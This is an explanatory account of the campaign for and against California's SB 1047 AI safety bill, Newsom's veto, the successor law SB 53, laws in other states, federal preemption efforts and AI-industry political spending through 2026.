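OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. But most of the campaign came after the Senate's 32–1 vote on 21 May. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, says in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that he had not expected such a large counter-offensive.

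In June more than 130 startup founders signed Y Combinator's letter, with its warning about jail. Andreessen Horowitz devoted a podcast episode to the bill and published its own open letter. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who did not yet support the bill, said on the podcast *In Good Company* that regulation of this kind was too early. People also argued about the bill on social media, often through memes. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July and compared the feud to the one between the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*. He also spoke at Y Combinator that month and told the audience he was open to dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division.

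Opponents increasingly cited one another in August. Lofgren and her colleagues cited Li's op-ed from early that month in their letter to Newsom on 15 August, the day of the last big amendments, and Pelosi cited both Li and the letter the next day. OpenAI then gave the politicians' opposition as a reason for a veto. An academic, members of Congress and a leading AI company appeared to agree, though part of that agreement rested on one disputed reading of the shutdown clause. The congressional letter also said the bill required companies to follow voluntary federal guidance that did not yet exist. According to Gandhi, some guidance did exist and the bill did not require anyone to follow it.

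Researchers at the University of California and Caltech also wrote open letters against the bill. On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, trade and policy groups including NetChoice, TechFreedom and Context Fund asked for a veto in a joint letter, which Chamber of Progress announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

After the legislature passed the bill, the campaign focused on Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended in 2020 in breach of the state's COVID rules. The American Prospect says Y Combinator, formally lobbying in California for the first time, also hired a lobbyist close to the governor. Y Combinator's head of policy, Luther Lowe, ran a "pressure campaign" in the state from Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for `Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024).

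The veto letter that Verdon signed had a website where visitors could add their names and a message to the governor. The letter's central sentence, that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development and have a downstream chilling effect", nearly repeats Andreessen Horowitz's June letter, and three of the firm's staff signed the veto letter. The firm may have drafted it, or the organisers may have copied the firm's wording. Either way, the 228 signatories were less independent of the firm's campaign than readers might assume from their number.

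Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest opponent but may not have been the most influential. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, calls the firm "only one of several major players" and attributes more influence to Ron Conway, an investor and major donor to Newsom. That account comes from the losing side and is partly guesswork about private conversations.

### Lobbying money

California's lobbying filings only partly show what the campaign cost, because companies that employ lobbyists must report their total spending each quarter but not how much they spent on each bill. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 from January to June 2024, and the Los Angeles Times notes that this covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Google's share was about $520,000, based on the quarterly average of $261,000 that LAist (2024) reported, which leaves less than $280,000 for Meta.

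Google's spending then jumped to $10.7 million between July and September, the largest quarterly total for any organisation in a decade. CalMatters (2024) found that Google gave $9.75 million of this to two associations, which spent almost that much on media consulting and on advertising against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That left less than $1 million for all of Google's other state lobbying, including against SB 1047.

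The totals for Google and Meta also don't include what Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator spent. Much of the campaign was cheap, since founders gave their signatures for free and posting on X costs nothing.

### The charge of effective-altruist influence

Opponents often presented SB 1047 as an effective-altruist project. When someone on X listed supporters of the bill who had EA ties, Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things." After the veto, Alliance for the Future described the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, as linked to the EA donors Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was by then in prison for fraud.

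Ball made the fullest case against the bill's backers in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, and had drafted the bill "in all but name". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services under the new law. Ball added that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to the movement for more housebuilding, which Wiener champions.

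The main facts about funding are correct, and Hendrycks helped write the bill. His company gave him a conflict of interest until he announced he would divest, and Astral Codex Ten says he gave away about $20 million in shares. The housing grants are much weaker evidence. They show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy had allies in common, but not that the money affected Wiener's views on AI.

Effective altruists were only part of the coalition behind the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee named three co-sponsors: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The last is a progressive group whose main interest was CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have created for researchers and startups. In the spring, the committee recorded support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", although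 Ball later wrote that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism had opposed the bill for months.

The sponsors' background helps explain why the bill dealt with mass casualties rather than discrimination or deepfakes, which other California bills covered. It does not show whether the thresholds were sensible or the duties workable, which readers can check in the text regardless of who paid for the drafting. Similarly, Andreessen Horowitz's investments do not make its legal arguments wrong.

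Supporters of the bill used the same tactic against its opponents. In the CalMatters opinion piece *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Gandhi attributed some of the fiercest opposition to effective accelerationists, whom he called "tech zealots". That fairly described where some of the opposition came from, but it did not address the objections of the Berkeley professors or the startups that relied on Llama.

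### The opinion polls

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on the wording. Sponsors of the bill paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). Both surveys described the bill in almost the same way, as requiring companies to test the most powerful AI systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Neither question included an argument against the bill.

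*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce that leaned against the bill. Respondents read that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The question did not mention safety testing, catastrophic harm or the bill's $100 million floor. The Chamber said it had taken the wording from the bill.

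The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, gave arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After complaints about its earlier polls, it wrote a new question with Ball and published it in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll (2024) | Paid for or run by | Respondents | Arguments given | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
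| David Binder Research, May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | For | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Both | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | Against | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | For | 78% | 12% |
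| AIPI with Ball, September | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters | Both | 62% | 25% |

The poll with Ball is the best guide to opinion in California, because Ball, a critic of the bill, helped write the question. The question mentioned audits, a new state board and the danger to open-source AI, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the bill.

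The answer options also affected the results. YouGov found that 80% of voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but it did not let them say they were unsure, so the figure did not show how many had no firm view. When AIPI asked Californians a similar question in July with that option, 52% said he should sign, 14% said he should veto and 34% were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 79% wanted him to sign, almost the same as in YouGov's poll.

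The polls also differed on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% of voters preferred federal policy and 25% preferred state policy. When AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted the state to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

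## Newsom's veto and the laws that followed

Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, so its supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly. The Legislature had not overridden a governor for more than four decades, and in practice the decision was Newsom's alone.

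Newsom hinted at his decision in September. At Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, he said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he wanted rules allowing "risk-taking, but not recklessness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. He also mentioned a possible chilling effect on open source, the main complaint in the letter Verdon signed asking for a veto. TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill* treats the Dreamforce remarks as an early sign of the veto. In an interview with the Los Angeles Times the same month, he called SB 1047 one of those bills where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". He vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline.

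### The veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Every opponent of the bill could agree with that, but he did not mention startups, open-weight models, legal liability or the shutdown requirement, the main subjects of the campaign against it.

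Newsom objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. The campaigners had argued almost the reverse, that the bill would reach too many developers.

The objection describes the final text accurately, because the cost floor would have kept cheap models outside the law however dangerous they were. But it is a weak reason for a veto, since rejecting the bill left both small and large models without rules. Astral Codex Ten expresses doubt that "a single person in the world" thought SB 1047 should fail for regulating too few models.

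Newsom was closer to the opponents when he complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Andrew Ng and others had likewise wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. Newsom added that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was true in that a developer's duties did not depend on what its customers did with the model. But the duties concerned only critical harms, and a general-purpose chatbot that drafts emails can also answer questions about pathogens. Astral Codex Ten points out that if terrorists retrained a published model, a rule for the people who deploy it would rely on the terrorists to comply.

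Newsom also wanted regulation to be based on "empirical evidence and science", and wrote that SB 1047 lacked an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Zoe Lofgren had similarly argued that safety testing was immature. Newsom pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, though the Trump administration renamed the institute the next year and gave it a new mission. Wiener answered in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". He also complained that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. The bill would itself have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, by making developers test their largest models and keep the results.

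Newsom sided with the bill's supporters on other questions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". Lofgren and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had wanted the state to leave the matter to the federal government, but Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

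### What moved Newsom

Several opponents had access to the governor, including Nancy Pelosi and Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyist, Jason Kinney. On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he was working on AI safeguards with Fei-Fei Li, another opponent, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. This is good evidence that he respected her judgement, but it does not show that her objection decided the veto, particularly since she had written about the shutdown requirement and open source, and his veto message mentioned neither.

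The winners' accounts mostly concern the public debate. Brice (2024) reports in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* that in December 2024, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz said he had been "driving the conversation" on SB 1047. He meant this as self-criticism because he thought a venture capitalist with an obvious bias should have a voice but let academics and technologists lead. Ng's thanks to Casado and Garry Tan show who organised the opposition. Neither account describes a conversation that changed Newsom's mind.

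The bill's supporters make stronger claims about the veto with less evidence. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" but named no meeting or donation. The blog Astral Codex Ten points to the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to Newsom's side in the 2021 recall election and helped rally technology companies behind him. The donation is on record, but the blog says only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and infers that Newsom owed him favours. It then suggests that something "vaguely similar" was probably true of Tan and of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. A donation made three years before the veto is consistent with many explanations for it, though politicians do often listen to donors.

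Newsom was still willing to regulate AI. Dean Ball, who welcomed the veto, noted in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that by Newsom's own count he had signed 17 other AI bills from the same session. Astral Codex Ten regards those signatures as political cover. Even if they were, a governor converted by e/acc would have been unlikely to choose them as cover, since the movement objects to most such laws. The simplest reading is that he wanted to regulate AI without the fight with California's largest industry that this bill would have caused.

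### The expert group and SB 53

Li led the expert group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. The group's final report, published in June 2025, supported much of what Wiener had wanted, though Astral Codex Ten had doubted that anything would come of the group. The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks of their models, and that the law protect whistleblowers and set up a system for reporting incidents. It also found training computation a useful threshold for now, preferably combined with other measures.

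Wiener wrote several of these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Ball had advised SB 1047's supporters to break it into smaller pieces, suggesting audits, whistleblower protections or transparency, and SB 53 included the last two.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, no cost floor |
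| Developers | Anyone who trained a covered model | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Release | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk | Allowed once the developer publishes its safety information |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
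| Other people's modifications | Partly the original developer's responsibility | No such responsibility |
| Audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Fines | 10% of training cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires a developer above a revenue threshold to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state can fine the developer for breaking its own promises. A developer that follows a poor framework has still complied with that duty. The law therefore relies on publicity instead of the legal standard of care in SB 1047. It creates no new liability for a catastrophe, although victims can still sue for negligence under older law. *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained* gives the revenue threshold, reporting deadlines and maximum fine in its summary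 of state laws.

This removed the best objections to the earlier bill. A company that publishes its weights does not have to predict how strangers will use them or vouch for versions that others have retrained. The duty to protect weights from theft covers only unreleased weights. A startup that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a "frontier developer" only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself, and even then it would be exempt from the main duties if its revenue were under $500 million. But the law also drops the power to stop a developer from releasing a model that the developer's own tests show to be dangerous.

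SB 53 is hard to reconcile with the reasons Newsom gave for his 2024 veto. It uses the same computation threshold, places its main duties on the richest companies, leaves out small specialised models, and does not vary its requirements according to where a system is used. If those features had decided the 2024 veto, he would have had nearly the same grounds to veto SB 53. The changes he accepted concerned liability, restrictions on release and the shutdown requirement. The campaigners had focused on those provisions, so their arguments may have influenced him more than his veto message suggests. He may also simply have faced less pressure, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and other large developers opposed it less fiercely than they had SB 1047. The two explanations are difficult to separate because a milder bill also attracts milder opposition.

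Andreessen Horowitz still objected to SB 53, although the bill dropped SB 1047's liability for developers. Casado had told the Fortune conference that this liability made SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills before American lawmakers, and called it a break with "30 to 40 years of policy". Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, acknowledged that SB 53 made some allowance for startups but criticised it for regulating how companies develop AI. He thought its greatest danger was that it set a precedent for states taking the lead. Two of his colleagues argued that many state AI laws might unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, a point the firm had already raised against SB 1047.

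David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, revived the charge of regulatory capture in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of using fear to promote state laws that hurt startups. The charge fit SB 53 slightly better than SB 1047, because a large AI company had endorsed the new law. But it is unclear why a company seeking protection from startups would support a law whose heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

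### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first more like SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators bring it close to SB 53. The agreed version dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

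Illinois lawmakers passed their own frontier-model safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California lawmakers took up auditing again in SB 813 and AB 1405. Auditing was the largest part of SB 1047 that SB 53 had left out. SB 813 grew out of a proposal to let the state approve independent bodies that would check AI systems against safety standards. AB 1405, in its original form, required AI auditors to enrol with the state and restricted their conflicts of interest. Both bills address the lack of rules for auditors, which had weakened SB 1047.

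### Federal preemption

Andreessen Horowitz had fought a federal order in 2023, but once states began to pass their own laws, the firm and its allies wanted federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Republican leaders revived the idea in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but again failed to pass it.

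In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress, signing an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order affected California most, which had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But a president cannot repeal a state's law. SB 53 took effect on schedule in January, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order.

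The next attempt at preemption came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, impose federal duties on AI developers. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption over the next seven weeks. They introduced the revised bill on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

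The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The federal bill is stricter than SB 53 in one important respect, because it brings back the outside audits in SB 1047. It also combines preemption with federal rules, whereas the ten-year ban would have left almost no regulation in place. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version.

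In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. For now, no act of Congress overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

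### Leading the Future

The campaign for preemption extended to elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation under a single national rulebook, though any national rulebook would give government a larger role than e/acc's founders accepted. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

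The network made an example of Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic that favours stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on that race at $21.3 million, which was somewhat below Stan's total and more than two-fifths of all they spent in the primaries.

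The AI networks became cautious after that. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, which Sledge attributes to public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

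White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner. More than two-thirds of that money came from crypto, so the count is a poor measure of Leading the Future alone. The network could still point to many winners, but White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that such a record means little because most of them were going to win anyway. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

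### The open-weights letter of 2026

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had more allies when they defended open models. Both were among the first 25 signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia published on 24 July. Eight days earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model. Lichtenberg reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of copying an American model through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The signatories defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and asked the government to address theft with narrower rules.

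Their case for open weights was more careful than the one Andreessen Horowitz had sent to Biden in 2023. They did not repeat its claim that researchers had solved the black-box problem, and they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified copies that are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. This argument is plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days, but weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute. The signatories also wanted the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, much as Wiener had proposed with CalCompute.

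A later copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has a much longer list of signatories, including Google and OpenAI, although both had kept their best models closed. Anthropic and Verdon's company, Extropic, are not on the list. Among accelerationist sympathisers, only the investors still had a visible part in these national campaigns. Andreessen took part through his firm and his donations, and Tan through Y Combinator.
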